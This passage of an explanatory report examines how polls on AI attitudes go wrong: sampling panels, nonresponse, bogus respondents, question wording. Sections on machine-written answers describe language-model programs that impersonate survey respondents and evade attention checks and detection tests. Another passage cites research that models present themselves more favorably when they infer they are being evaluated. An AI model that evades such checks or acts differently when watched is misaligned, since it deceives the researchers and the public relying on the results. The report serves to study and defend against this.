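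The two samples differed less in their opinions than in their experience with AI. A ban on developing sentient AI had the support of 57% on Prolific and 66% in the other sample, and people on Prolific also saw AI as less of a threat. The researchers checked whether age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI could explain the difference in perceived threat. Together, those traits predicted that the Prolific sample would be the more worried of the two, so correcting for them would have widened the gap. Adjusting a Prolific survey for AI use may therefore not make it representative. The same problem could affect the rough correction to Enock and Margetts' British results, which assumes that AI users on Prolific think like AI users elsewhere.

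GESIS, a German social science institute, recruited 1,768 people through adverts on Facebook and Instagram and another 800 from a national survey that had chosen its respondents at random. In the 2023 data, regular ChatGPT use was twice as common among those recruited through adverts. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) also compares the samples across all the answers, and reports an average relative difference of 37% for the question on ChatGPT use but only 15% for four statements of opinion about AI. The chatbot example suggests a possible reason. The share of users in that sample was 21 points too high, but this shifted the opinion result by only about 5 points, because the opinions of users and non-users were only 25 points apart.

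Sign-up panels also differ widely from one another. EMI Research Solutions' *Everyone's Using Generative AI, Right?* found that use of ChatGPT ranged from 26% in one panel to 55% in another. A second EMI survey found a range of 35% to 65%. EMI sells samples blended from several panels, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such differences, but the differences are too large to be due to chance unless the samples were tiny.

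Comparisons between separate national polls are harder to interpret. In late 2025, an online survey of 5,660 people by Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research found that 35% used ChatGPT weekly, 24% used Gemini and 13% used Meta AI, according to Aigazine's *35% of Americans Use ChatGPT Weekly as AI Tools Become Mainstream*. In March 2026, Epoch AI's poll on a random-address panel found 31%, 21% and 8%, according to the Ipsos (2026) topline. AI use was growing at the time, so a real fall is unlikely, and differences between the samples are a plausible explanation. But the first poll represented registered voters and the second all adults, and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) doesn't explain how Blue Rose found its respondents.

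Random samples don't always give the lower number. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38% of adults on its random panel in November 2025 said they never used AI for personal activities in everyday life, so about 62% used it at least occasionally. That is more than the 55% or so in the Blue Rose survey who had used any AI service in the past week. Occasional users may not have used AI in the past week, so the difference in wording probably affected the results more than the difference in sampling.

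### Checking samples against known facts

No official record shows how many Americans worry about AI, so nobody can check a poll's estimate. But researchers can ask the same people about things the government already measures and check those answers. Mercer and Lau did this in June and July 2021 with 29,937 adults in six samples, using the same questionnaire and weighting for all six. They compared the results with 28 benchmarks on subjects such as work, health, family and voting. The error is the average distance from the benchmarks in percentage points.

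| Sample | Source of respondents | Cumulative response rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability panel 1 | Random addresses | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| Probability panel 2 | Random addresses | 3% | 3.0 |
| Probability panel 3 | Random addresses | 7% | 2.5 |
| Opt-in sample 1 | Marketplace drawing on many panels | Unknown | 6.4 |
| Opt-in sample 2 | One panel | Unknown | 6.1 |
| Opt-in sample 3 | One panel plus three marketplaces | Unknown | 5.0 |

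The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the random ones by 2.6. The difference was greatest among adults under 30, for whom the average error was 11.2 points in the opt-in samples and 3.6 in the random ones. For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in samples were nearly as accurate as the random ones. Mercer and Lau attribute much of this to people who give false answers to earn the reward. Headlines about what "Gen Z" thinks of AI therefore deserve particular suspicion when they are based on an opt-in panel. So do opt-in results on AI at work, because the opt-in samples understated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the past week by 12 points.

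The random panels did badly on one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 election. All three overstated it by 8 or 9 percentage points, because people who vote and volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys. Two of the opt-in samples came within one percentage point of the true figure.

Enns and Marshall object that three opt-in samples can't represent all opt-in samples. Two of the three drew on marketplaces, where the origin of respondents is hard to trace, and all three relied on simple quotas. Enns, Goranson and colleagues report that when Verasight put Pew's questions to its own panel, it did better than all three. Verasight might not have published a worse result, but the objection is fair because there is older evidence that careful selection can make opt-in samples more accurate. In 2016 Pew compared nine opt-in samples with its own panel. One opt-in sample did better than all the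 others and Pew's panel, and YouGov later revealed that it had supplied that sample.

Before any weighting, YouGov searches a very large panel for a set of people who together resemble the country on many traits, including political ones. It has the answers its members gave at earlier elections, which a pollster calling strangers lacks. Pew Research Center reports that the best-performing sample took account of internet use, voter registration, party and ideology as well as the standard demographic traits. That fits Pew's finding that the choice of traits matters more than the statistical method. Both organizations have changed their methods since. Pew now samples addresses instead of telephone numbers and weights on more traits. The 2021 study does not name its suppliers, so it can't show how the two compared by then.

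Elections provide another test. Enns and Marshall cite an analysis of 355 polls from the last two months before the 2020 election, in which probability samples had an average error of 6 points and did worse than other polls. All 81 probability samples overestimated Joe Biden's share. In 2024 probability samples were 0.9 points more accurate overall, but about a point less accurate among pollsters who were open about their methods. This evidence is less relevant to AI polling, because balancing a panel by party and past vote corrects for what decides elections, but party is a weak guide to views on AI. In Pew's June survey, as Roser notes, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

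On the other side, Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, call the evidence for random samples overwhelming. They work for NORC, which sells access to a random panel. Enns and Marshall reply that the most recent review Bilgen and Dutwin rely on used data from 1999 to 2012. Mercer and Lau's study is newer and larger than anything in that review, and it makes a random-address panel the safer choice for estimating what share of the public holds a given view of AI, especially since the opt-in companies' best results come from politics.

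### What opt-in panels are good for

Many questions about AI don't need an exact national percentage, and opt-in surveys are cheaper and faster than random ones. Gallup uses both kinds, and also values opt-in surveys for very large samples and for groups too rare to find by post. For example, a researcher who wants 400 nurses who use AI at work would have to write to very many random addresses to find them.

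Sign-up panels are best suited to experiments. A researcher who wants to know whether the phrase "slow down AI" attracts more support than "pause AI" can show each version to a random half of the respondents. The sample may favor AI more than the public does, but both halves share that bias, so the comparison is fair. Suppose one wording adds 10 points of support among chatbot users and 4 among non-users. The true effect on the public is about 7 points, and a panel with 70% users would report about 8. That error is about 1 point, whereas the same panel was more than 5 points off on the simple percentage. The error grows if the wording affects different people very differently, and *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* warns that a message which persuades Prolific's unusually secular and liberal members may not persuade others.

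### Is a 3% sample still random?

If only 3 of every 100 people invited take part, the respondents have largely selected themselves, even if the pollster chose whom to invite at random. YouGov made this point in 2016 about a panel with a response rate of around 2%, complaining that its marketing gave the "misimpression that it is actually a probability sample". Enns and Marshall think it extremely unlikely that the two or three people in 100 who respond are like the rest. They describe an expensive random-sample survey from October 2020 that had Biden ahead by 20.8 points, more than 16 points above his actual lead.

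The damage from non-response depends on two things:

$$\text{bias} = (1-r)\,(\bar{y}_{\text{answered}} - \bar{y}_{\text{did not}})$$

Here *r* is the response rate and the two averages are the results among people who answered and people who didn't. If 50% of the first group and 45% of the second are worried about AI, a response rate of 3% gives a bias of about 4.9 points. At the 1990s rate of 36%, the bias would have been 3.2 points, only about a third smaller. If the two groups held the same views, there would be no bias at either rate. In Mercer and Lau's study, the panel with the lowest response rate, 1.4%, was the most accurate of the six. Enns and Marshall cite an analysis of the 2020 American National Election Study, which reached too few supporters of Donald Trump even with a response rate of 36.7%.

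Pew's results on AI could be biased if the people who ignore its letters think differently about AI. These people vote and volunteer less than those who respond. If voters were 10 points more worried about AI than non-voters, a sample with 9 points too many voters would overstate worry by about 0.9 points, and Pew now removes most of that error by weighting on confirmed turnout. A larger error would require a trait that Pew doesn't weight on and that affects both whether people answer surveys and what they think of AI. General distrust of institutions could be such a trait. Bilgen and Dutwin call the errors of probability samples "measurable, bounded, and understood", which is true of sampling error but not of error from nonresponse, since nobody has interviewed the 97% who don't take part.

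### Why a bigger sample doesn't help

In early 2021 about 250,000 Facebook users a week answered a survey on COVID-19, enough for a margin of error of about 0.2 points. By the end of May the survey estimated that 70% of adults had had at least one vaccine dose, but the official count was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A survey by Axios and Ipsos was far more accurate, with about 1,000 people per round drawn from the same random-address panel that Epoch AI now uses for its polls on AI. Its 95% range contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

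Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, explain the failure by splitting the error of any unweighted survey into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

The first part, $\rho$, is the correlation between what people would answer and whether they answer at all. The middle part is a square root that depends on the population *N* and the sample *n*. The last, $\sigma$, is the spread of answers in the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. With roughly 255 million adults and 250,000 respondents, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only about 0.01, which most researchers would dismiss, is enough to produce an error of 17 points. Random selection typically keeps the correlation within about 0.00006 of zero in a population of this size, which is why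 a random sample of 1,000 people can be enough. Jesus College, Oxford, quotes a comparison with soup, where a taste shows how salty it is, whatever the size of the pot, provided someone has stirred it.

As an estimate of the vaccination rate, the 250,000 answers were about as accurate as a simple random sample of nine people, which would typically be off by 17 points (0.5 divided by the square root of 9 is 0.17). Pew's study of opt-in weighting found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Increasing the sample from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 cut the calculated margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points. The AI company Anthropic's 2026 survey of 52,000 people would have a margin of error of 0.4 points by the usual formula, but that figure would mean little unless readers knew how the company found the respondents.

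The Facebook survey didn't weight on education or race, and people without a degree were underrepresented by almost 20 points. But this can't fully explain the error, because a US Census Bureau survey that ran at the same time did weight on both, and its estimate in May was still 14 points too high. The Bureau surveyed about 75,000 people every two weeks, choosing households at random from the roughly 81% for which it had an email address or mobile number.

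## Careless, false and machine-written answers

A sample can match the country on every trait that pollsters weight on and still mislead, because some respondents may not be telling the truth. In November 2024, Pew asked 11,114 members of opt-in panels four questions to which almost nobody could honestly answer yes. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up, and 9% said they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Another 8% said they had served on a class of icebreaker that has only ever had two ships, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Overall, 18% said yes to at least one question.

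### Why people give false answers

Money is the main reason people cheat on opt-in panels. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of methods, imagines someone with five opt-in panel accounts. If each account completed 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, that person would earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 each, so cheating would bring in about $22 a month.

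Many paid surveys start with screening questions and turn away people who don't fit, which gives respondents a reason to answer yes whatever the question. False respondents also tend to claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers often look for people in those groups.

Some people who answer online surveys aren't in the country being surveyed. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, studied accounts with a poor record on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. He showed their owners pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an aubergine, and 96% gave the Indian name. He also found people buying and selling accounts on Facebook, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Other bad answers come from genuine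 participants who are bored or distracted. Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich, estimates in the same article that 5% to 10% of online survey data is junk, depending on the platform.

### Why rare opinions suffer most

Suppose a share *b* of the sample says yes to everything and everyone else is honest. If the true share of people who hold a belief is *p*, the poll will report

$$b + (1-b)\,p$$

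If *b* is 5%, a belief that 2% of people hold appears at about 7% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02). A belief that 50% hold appears at 52.5%, and one that 90% hold appears at 90.5%. The estimate for the rare belief is more than three times too high, while the other two are close to the true figures. Random clicking would inflate the rare belief less. If the same 5% chose yes half the time, it would appear at 4.4%.

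### The Holocaust poll

In December 2023 *The Economist* published a YouGov poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". The magazine said the poll made "alarming reading", and the result became international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024).

Pew had reason to doubt the poll because it measured a rare opinion and its startling result was about young people. In January 2024, Pew asked five of the poll's questions, word for word, of 5,140 adults on its own panel, which is recruited from randomly selected addresses. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, the same share as in every other age group. The results also differed on abortion, with 48% of young adults in the opt-in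 poll wanting it to be illegal always or with only special exceptions, compared with 23% on Pew's panel.

An earlier Pew experiment suggests that the cause was false answers. In February 2022 Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no one has one, but 12% of those who said they were under 30 and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic answered yes.

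By the formula above, about 17.5% of the young respondents would have had to say yes to everything to turn 3% into 20%. That is somewhat more than in the submarine test. It is still too few to explain the answers on abortion, because even if all of those people had chosen an anti-abortion answer, 23% would have become only about 36%. Either the poll had more false respondents than that, some of whom rejected the Holocaust statement, or its genuine young respondents were also unusual.

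Pew also disliked the question, because some people agree with any statement they are shown and "myth" can be understood in more than one way. But both polls used the same words, so wording alone can't explain the gap between their results. In March 2024 *The Economist* added an editor's note about Pew's findings to its article, *One in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth* (2024).

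False respondents can also create a trend. In 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, used a YouGov survey to report that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. But a long-running random-sample survey found that it fell from 12% to 9% across Great Britain over the same years, according to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* YouGov then re-examined its data and found enough fraudulent respondents to move the main result by "a few points", and the Bible Society retracted the report in March 2026. If true churchgoing had stayed at 8% and the 2018 survey had contained no false respondents, just over 4% of the 2024 sample answering yes to everything would have been enough to produce the 12% result.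 False respondents could distort any opt-in series on AI in the same way.

### Questions about extinction

Some AI polls ask about extreme outcomes. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults online about the risk of human extinction within 10 and 50 years. Pew's evidence on false answers comes from other subjects, so applying it to extinction is an inference, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject. If 3% of adults really believed that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years, and 10% of an opt-in sample said yes to every question, the poll would show almost 13% holding that belief.

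In Mercer's survey, between 6% and 10% of respondents endorsed each claim that was almost certainly false. So if a similar share of an unscreened opt-in sample answered yes to a yes-or-no question about extinction, the true figure could be zero. A pollster could test for this by listing an absurd threat alongside AI. If 9% of respondents called the absurd threat likely, a result of 12% for AI wouldn't mean much.

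When a survey asks for a probability instead, using the median offers some protection against careless or false answers. If honest respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% on average and 5% of the sample drag the slider to 100, the mean rises to 14.5%, but the median moves only from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of the honest answers.

### Programs that fill in surveys

Until recently, nonsensical answers usually exposed automated respondents. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that uses a language model to complete whole questionnaires as an invented person with a given age, education, income and home state. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), he ran most of his experiments 300 times, with a new invented person each time. The program made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts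 at 20 standard attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never answered that it had done something impossible, so questions like Mercer's wouldn't have detected it either.

Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change who was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 people. Each fake answer would have cost about five cents, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). So few would have been needed because the race was close. A lead of one percentage point in a poll of 1,599 is only 16 people, and each fake supporter of the trailing candidate cuts that lead by one.

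Most results on AI are not that close. If an opt-in poll of 1,599 people matched Pew's June result (52% more concerned, 9% more excited), closing the gap would require adding 688 fake enthusiasts. But adding only 64 would push the concerned share below half.

These figures show what fake answers could do once they were in a poll. Westwood had his program answer his own questionnaires. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that he never tested whether it could join a commercial panel, build up a believable history there and escape notice. They also complain that he kept his code private, which prevents others from checking the result, though publishing it would have helped fraudsters. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their objection about the panel is sound,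 so the number of such programs now on survey platforms has to be measured.

Two studies from 2026 differ on how common AI-written survey answers are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that one of them, funded by Prolific, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. That study used only participants with good records, and outsiders can't examine Prolific's detection tool.

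Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. They kept the five tests that humans rarely failed and AI programs often failed. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. Across seven online platforms, the share who did ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, and was 8.6% at Verasight and 19.6% at Qualtrics. Prolific's difference from the in-person group could be due to chance. The samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform, and a person who pastes in text from elsewhere might also fail. The results are therefore probably better for ranking platforms than for estimating how many respondents were machines.

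The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, the average fell from 2.33 to 1.22 once the researchers removed the suspect answers. A poll with many machine-written answers may therefore make the public look more relaxed about AI than it is, at least on questions like this one.

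Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all their tests to build a program that would pass them. The final version went undetected but cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid $1, so nobody would run it for the reward. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes the people who use such programs as participants trying to earn a few dollars, but someone who wanted to change a poll's result would have a different motive. They could buy 52 fake answers for about $324, though they would also have to get 52 accounts into the sample.

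### Defences and their limits

The two most common checks miss most people who give bogus answers. An attention check tells respondents to pick a particular answer, and a speed check flags those who finish implausibly fast. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, a study of 62,639 respondents, found that 84% of the bogus ones passed the attention check, 87% passed the speed check and 76% passed both. On the crowdsourcing site in the study, bogus respondents were slower than the others, taking a median of nearly 12 minutes compared with about 8.

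Mercer compared three stronger methods on his 11,114 respondents: removing everyone who claimed any of the four near-impossible things, using an automated service to test people before the survey started, and asking for a name and address and keeping only people who appeared in a national voter file. He judged the results partly by how many of the remaining respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, and partly by how much more often people chose an answer when it was listed first. The order shouldn't matter to people who read all the options.

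| Method | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 | Average gain from being listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Near-impossible claims | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Automated service | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Matching to the voter file made the sample worse. About half of respondents refused to give their details, and these people were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some of the bogus respondents supplied details good enough to match a real voter. Identity checks may work better when people join a panel than when they take a survey. Zhang and colleagues note that the platforms with few failures have sign-up procedures that seem to stop anyone from running many programs at once. Someone with a bought account could still get past such a check.

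Removing false answers doesn't make a sample representative, and can expose a different bias. Before any screening, Mercer's respondents split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, close to Trump's real lead of about two points. Removing people who made near-impossible claims put Harris three points ahead, and screening with the automated service put her six ahead. Respondents who gave false answers tended to say they had voted for Trump, probably because he had won, which hid a surplus of Harris voters among the honest respondents. Similarly, an opt-in sample could still have too many chatbot users after screening.

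Recruitment by post avoids most of the problem, since nobody can volunteer for the panel or join it more than once. In Pew's 2020 study, 1% of respondents from address-based panels were bogus, compared with 5% from opt-in panels. Westwood thinks address-based samples are probably immune to mass-produced answers. Individual members could still ask a chatbot what to say, but each would spoil only one interview. The drawbacks of random sampling are its cost and very low response rate.

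### Replacing respondents with simulations

Some companies have replaced human respondents with language models, a method called "silicon sampling". A researcher gives a model a profile, such as a 52-year-old Republican woman from Ohio without a degree, and has it answer as that person would. Repeating this for thousands of profiles that together match the census produces results that look like a poll. *Simulating Public Opinion* sets out the case for the method: surveys are slow and expensive, and fewer people respond to them, while language models have absorbed human beliefs and prejudices from their training text. Earlier studies also found that, given the right profile, models can reproduce the opinions of groups.

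Later tests have been less encouraging. Kennedy says that many studies, including Pew's own experiments, have found that simulated answers stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate how much people disagree. Pew's business is interviewing real people, but nothing it has published depends on simulations failing. Models also tend to give socially desirable answers. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites research in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 presented themselves more favorably when they could infer that they were being evaluated.

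Westwood's simulated respondents rarely gave a neutral answer, a flaw that could shift a median. When asked about a US military strike, fewer than 1% of them neither favoured nor opposed it, compared with about 23% of real respondents in an earlier study. (Westwood was trying to produce believable individuals, not an accurate population.) In YouGov's August 2025 poll, the median answer was "neither positive nor negative", which 16% of respondents chose. If a simulation reproduced the other answers correctly but split that 16% evenly between the two sides, 53% of the sample would be negative and the median would become "somewhat negative".

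AI is an especially bad subject for this method because opinion and experience have changed so quickly. A model trained on text that ended in December 2022 would have had no data on the shift in Pew's median by the following summer, and almost nothing about living with chatbots. A researcher can update the model with recent poll results, but those polls still require interviews with real people.

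## Wording the question and the answer options

In 2025, Ipsos and Pew polled Americans about AI less than three months apart and got results that are hard to reconcile. In March and April, Ipsos (2025) asked about 1,000 adults under 75 whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", and 42% agreed while 41% disagreed. In June, Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned.

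The median respondents in the two polls are closer together than they appear from those figures. Of the 83% of Ipsos respondents who gave an opinion, 50.6% agreed, so the median respondent among them was almost exactly on the line between agreeing and disagreeing. Pew's median respondent was barely "more concerned". Someone whose concern slightly outweighs their excitement, and who can't decide whether AI products do more good than harm, would be near the middle of both polls.

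That doesn't remove the whole difference. Pew offered a middle answer, which 38% chose, but even if they had all said "more excited", concern would still have led by 50% to 48%. Different samples aren't the main reason either, because Ipsos also found plenty of worry when it asked about feelings. People can find AI products useful and still be nervous about them, and in the same Ipsos survey, 64% of Americans agreed that the products made them nervous, while 28% disagreed. When asked whether the products made them excited, 38% agreed and 53% disagreed.

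A third poll falls between the other two. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks for society and let them answer "about equal".

| Question | Positive | Middle | Negative | Unsure or no answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? (Ipsos) | 42% | – | 41% | 17% | On the line between agree and disagree |
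| Do AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks? (YouGov) | 25% | 20% | 36% | 19% | About equal |
| Does AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? (Pew) | 10% | 38% | 50% | 1% | More concerned |

Among people who took a side, 41% were positive in YouGov's poll and 51% in Ipsos's. A middle option that drew equally from both sides would have changed this share only slightly, so the word "society" may explain much of the difference. Responses were also more negative than positive in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), which asked about risks and benefits to society separately. In that survey, 57% rated the risks as high or very high, and 25% rated the benefits that way.

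### Good for whom?

Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, attributes the contradiction to what people picture when they read the word "AI". On 30 October 2025 it asked 500 American adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of. Most said tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others said virtual assistants, search, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some said a future AI unlike anything they currently used.

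The bigger divide was between respondents who had considered effects on society and those who hadn't. About 64% had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information, and they agreed with the statement by 62% to 10%. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, and they disagreed by 39% to 31%.

The second group had only about 180 people, so its 8-point lead for "disagree" has a margin of error of about 12 points, and opinion in that group might be evenly split. The 31-point gap in agreement between the groups is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that thinking about society turns people against AI. Respondents explained their answers only after giving them, and someone who already disliked AI would have had good reason to mention lost jobs.

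Second Raven also didn't reproduce the result it set out to explain. It calls its topline "familiar", but only 20% of its respondents disagreed, compared with 41% of Ipsos's. Even if all 500 people had thought about society, only 39% would have disagreed, so no mixture of its two groups could match Ipsos. The answer options may have differed, since 30% of Second Raven's respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 17% of Ipsos's. The samples may have differed too. Second Raven calls its respondents "census-matched" but doesn't say where it found them. It used AI-assisted interviews, and people willing to discuss AI with an AI interviewer may like AI more than most people do. The article recommends this method and names no author or funder.

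Ipsos's own survey has stronger evidence for the same idea, because Ipsos asked the same sample about AI's effects on their own jobs and on the country's job market. Among Americans with a job, 33% expected AI to improve their own job over the next three to five years and 16% expected it to make their job worse. For the country's job market, 20% of Americans expected an improvement and 43% expected harm. YouGov's August questions about people's own lives and about society, described earlier, show a smaller reversal of the same kind. Both pollsters found that Americans are more hopeful about AI's effects on themselves than on the country as a whole.

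### What counts as AI

A pollster can define AI to narrow the range of things people imagine. Pew introduces its questions by describing AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" and giving recognising speech or pictures as examples. The description has hardly changed since 2021, which makes results from different years easier to compare. But it predates ChatGPT, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day may not think of speech recognition as AI.

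Ipsos asks about "products and services", which steers people towards things they buy and use. But in the same survey, only 44% of Americans agreed that they knew which products and services use AI, and 40% disagreed, so many of them were judging a category they couldn't identify.

The name of a technology may matter less than what it is doing. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) describes an experiment in which groups of 41 to 47 people rated the fairness of a system that either evaluated workers or assigned them work. When the system evaluated workers, its average rating was 3.74 if it was called an "algorithm" and 3.15 if it was called a "computer program". When it assigned work, the averages were 5.73 and 5.91. Changing the task moved the rating by about two points or more, while changing the name moved it by 0.6 at most, and in opposite directions for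 the two tasks. With groups this small, the effect of the name could be chance.

Pollsters can find out what people picture before a survey starts, through focus groups or by asking a few people to explain their answers. Pew Research Center often does this, according to its methods guide, *Writing Survey Questions*, but academic surveys of AI seldom do. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys and found that 38 reported no feedback from participants at the design stage.

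### Middle answers and "not sure"

A middle answer suits people who are torn, but it is also an easy choice for people who have never thought about the question. Removing it doesn't give either group a firmer opinion, and it can make the public look more divided than it is.

Answers also depend on whether a survey is conducted by telephone or online. A telephone interviewer can accept "neither" or "don't know" from someone who volunteers it, but an online respondent usually sees only the listed options. Pew's guide reports that when Pew moved its surveys from telephone to online, results changed more for questions that used to draw such volunteered answers than for most others. A difference between a Quinnipiac telephone poll and a Pew online poll may therefore come partly from how each handles people without a firm view.

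A slide in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) shows very different answers to two similar questions. Blue Rose is a polling firm that, among other work, tests which messages help Democrats. Asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% of Americans were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure. Asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% were pessimistic, leaving at most 15% who were neither. According to the slide, both results come from online polling in January 2026. The question that mentioned "society" again drew more negative answers, and far more people gave no clear view. A writer could cite the same slide as evidence that Americans lean towards pessimism or that they are about evenly split.

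### Agreeing with a statement

Another weakness of the Ipsos question is that it asks people to agree or disagree with a single statement. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit researchers call acquiescence. Pew's guide says the tendency is stronger among people with less education or less knowledge of the subject, and stronger still when an interviewer is present. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%.

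An effect of that size could turn the Ipsos tie into a clear result. If 10% of respondents had agreed regardless of the statement, only 32 of the 42 points of agreement would be real. Among the remaining 90% of respondents, the shares would be

$$\frac{42-10}{90} \approx 36\% \text{ agree}, \qquad \frac{41}{90} \approx 46\% \text{ disagree}$$

Ipsos could check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that AI products have more drawbacks than benefits. If 10% of people agree with anything, about 51% would agree with the reversed statement and 32% would disagree. Polls of the same public would then find either a tie or a 19-point lead for the drawbacks, depending on which version they used. Averaging the results from the two versions would remove most of the bias.

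Many questions about AI policy also have this format. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic survey, asked how much people agreed or disagreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. Its question about risk was better balanced. The scale ran from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so a habit of agreeing would not have favored either end.

Acquiescence can also create false patterns. If less educated people agree more readily with everything, they will seem more supportive of both regulating AI and letting companies develop it freely, and a researcher might mistake this for confusion or a real difference between social classes. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* shows that acquiescence can distort estimates of how common a belief is and how closely it is related to other beliefs. Pew's guide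 recommends asking people to choose between two statements instead. This removes the automatic "agree", but the pollster then has to make both statements equally fair.

### Arguments inside the question

Pollsters often explain a proposal before asking about it, and the explanation can contain an argument. In April 2023, for example, before asking 20,810 people about a six-month pause, YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". The pause got the 69% support mentioned earlier, but critics objected that respondents had heard only one side.

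YouGov tested the objection a few days later. It divided 1,000 adult citizens at random among three versions of the question.

| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The original, with the technology leaders' fears | 61% | 19% |
| The original plus critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research | 60% | 20% |

YouGov reasonably concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect, but the test could have missed a moderate one. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 7.5 points, so the 4-point gain from the one-sided argument is consistent with a true effect anywhere from slightly negative to about 11 points. Reducing that margin to 4 points would have taken about 1,150 people per version. The reply to the technology leaders was also rather weak, since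 it set unnamed "critics" against more than 1,000 leaders.

Supporters still outnumbered opponents by 35 points when the question included no arguments. This answers the main objection, that the one-sided introduction had created the majority. Rethink Priorities (2023) found a smaller majority, 51%, with its own two-sided question.

The original wording got 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second. This drop of 8 percentage points is larger than any difference between the three versions. YouGov notes that the first poll took place soon after the technology leaders' letter. The second poll also covered only citizens and asked different questions beforehand.

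### Earlier questions and named causes

Earlier questions can change people's answers by bringing a subject to mind. In a 2008 example from Pew's guide, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when asked straight after a question about President George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% otherwise. A survey that asks about deepfakes, scams and lost jobs before asking whether AI is good for society could have a similar effect.

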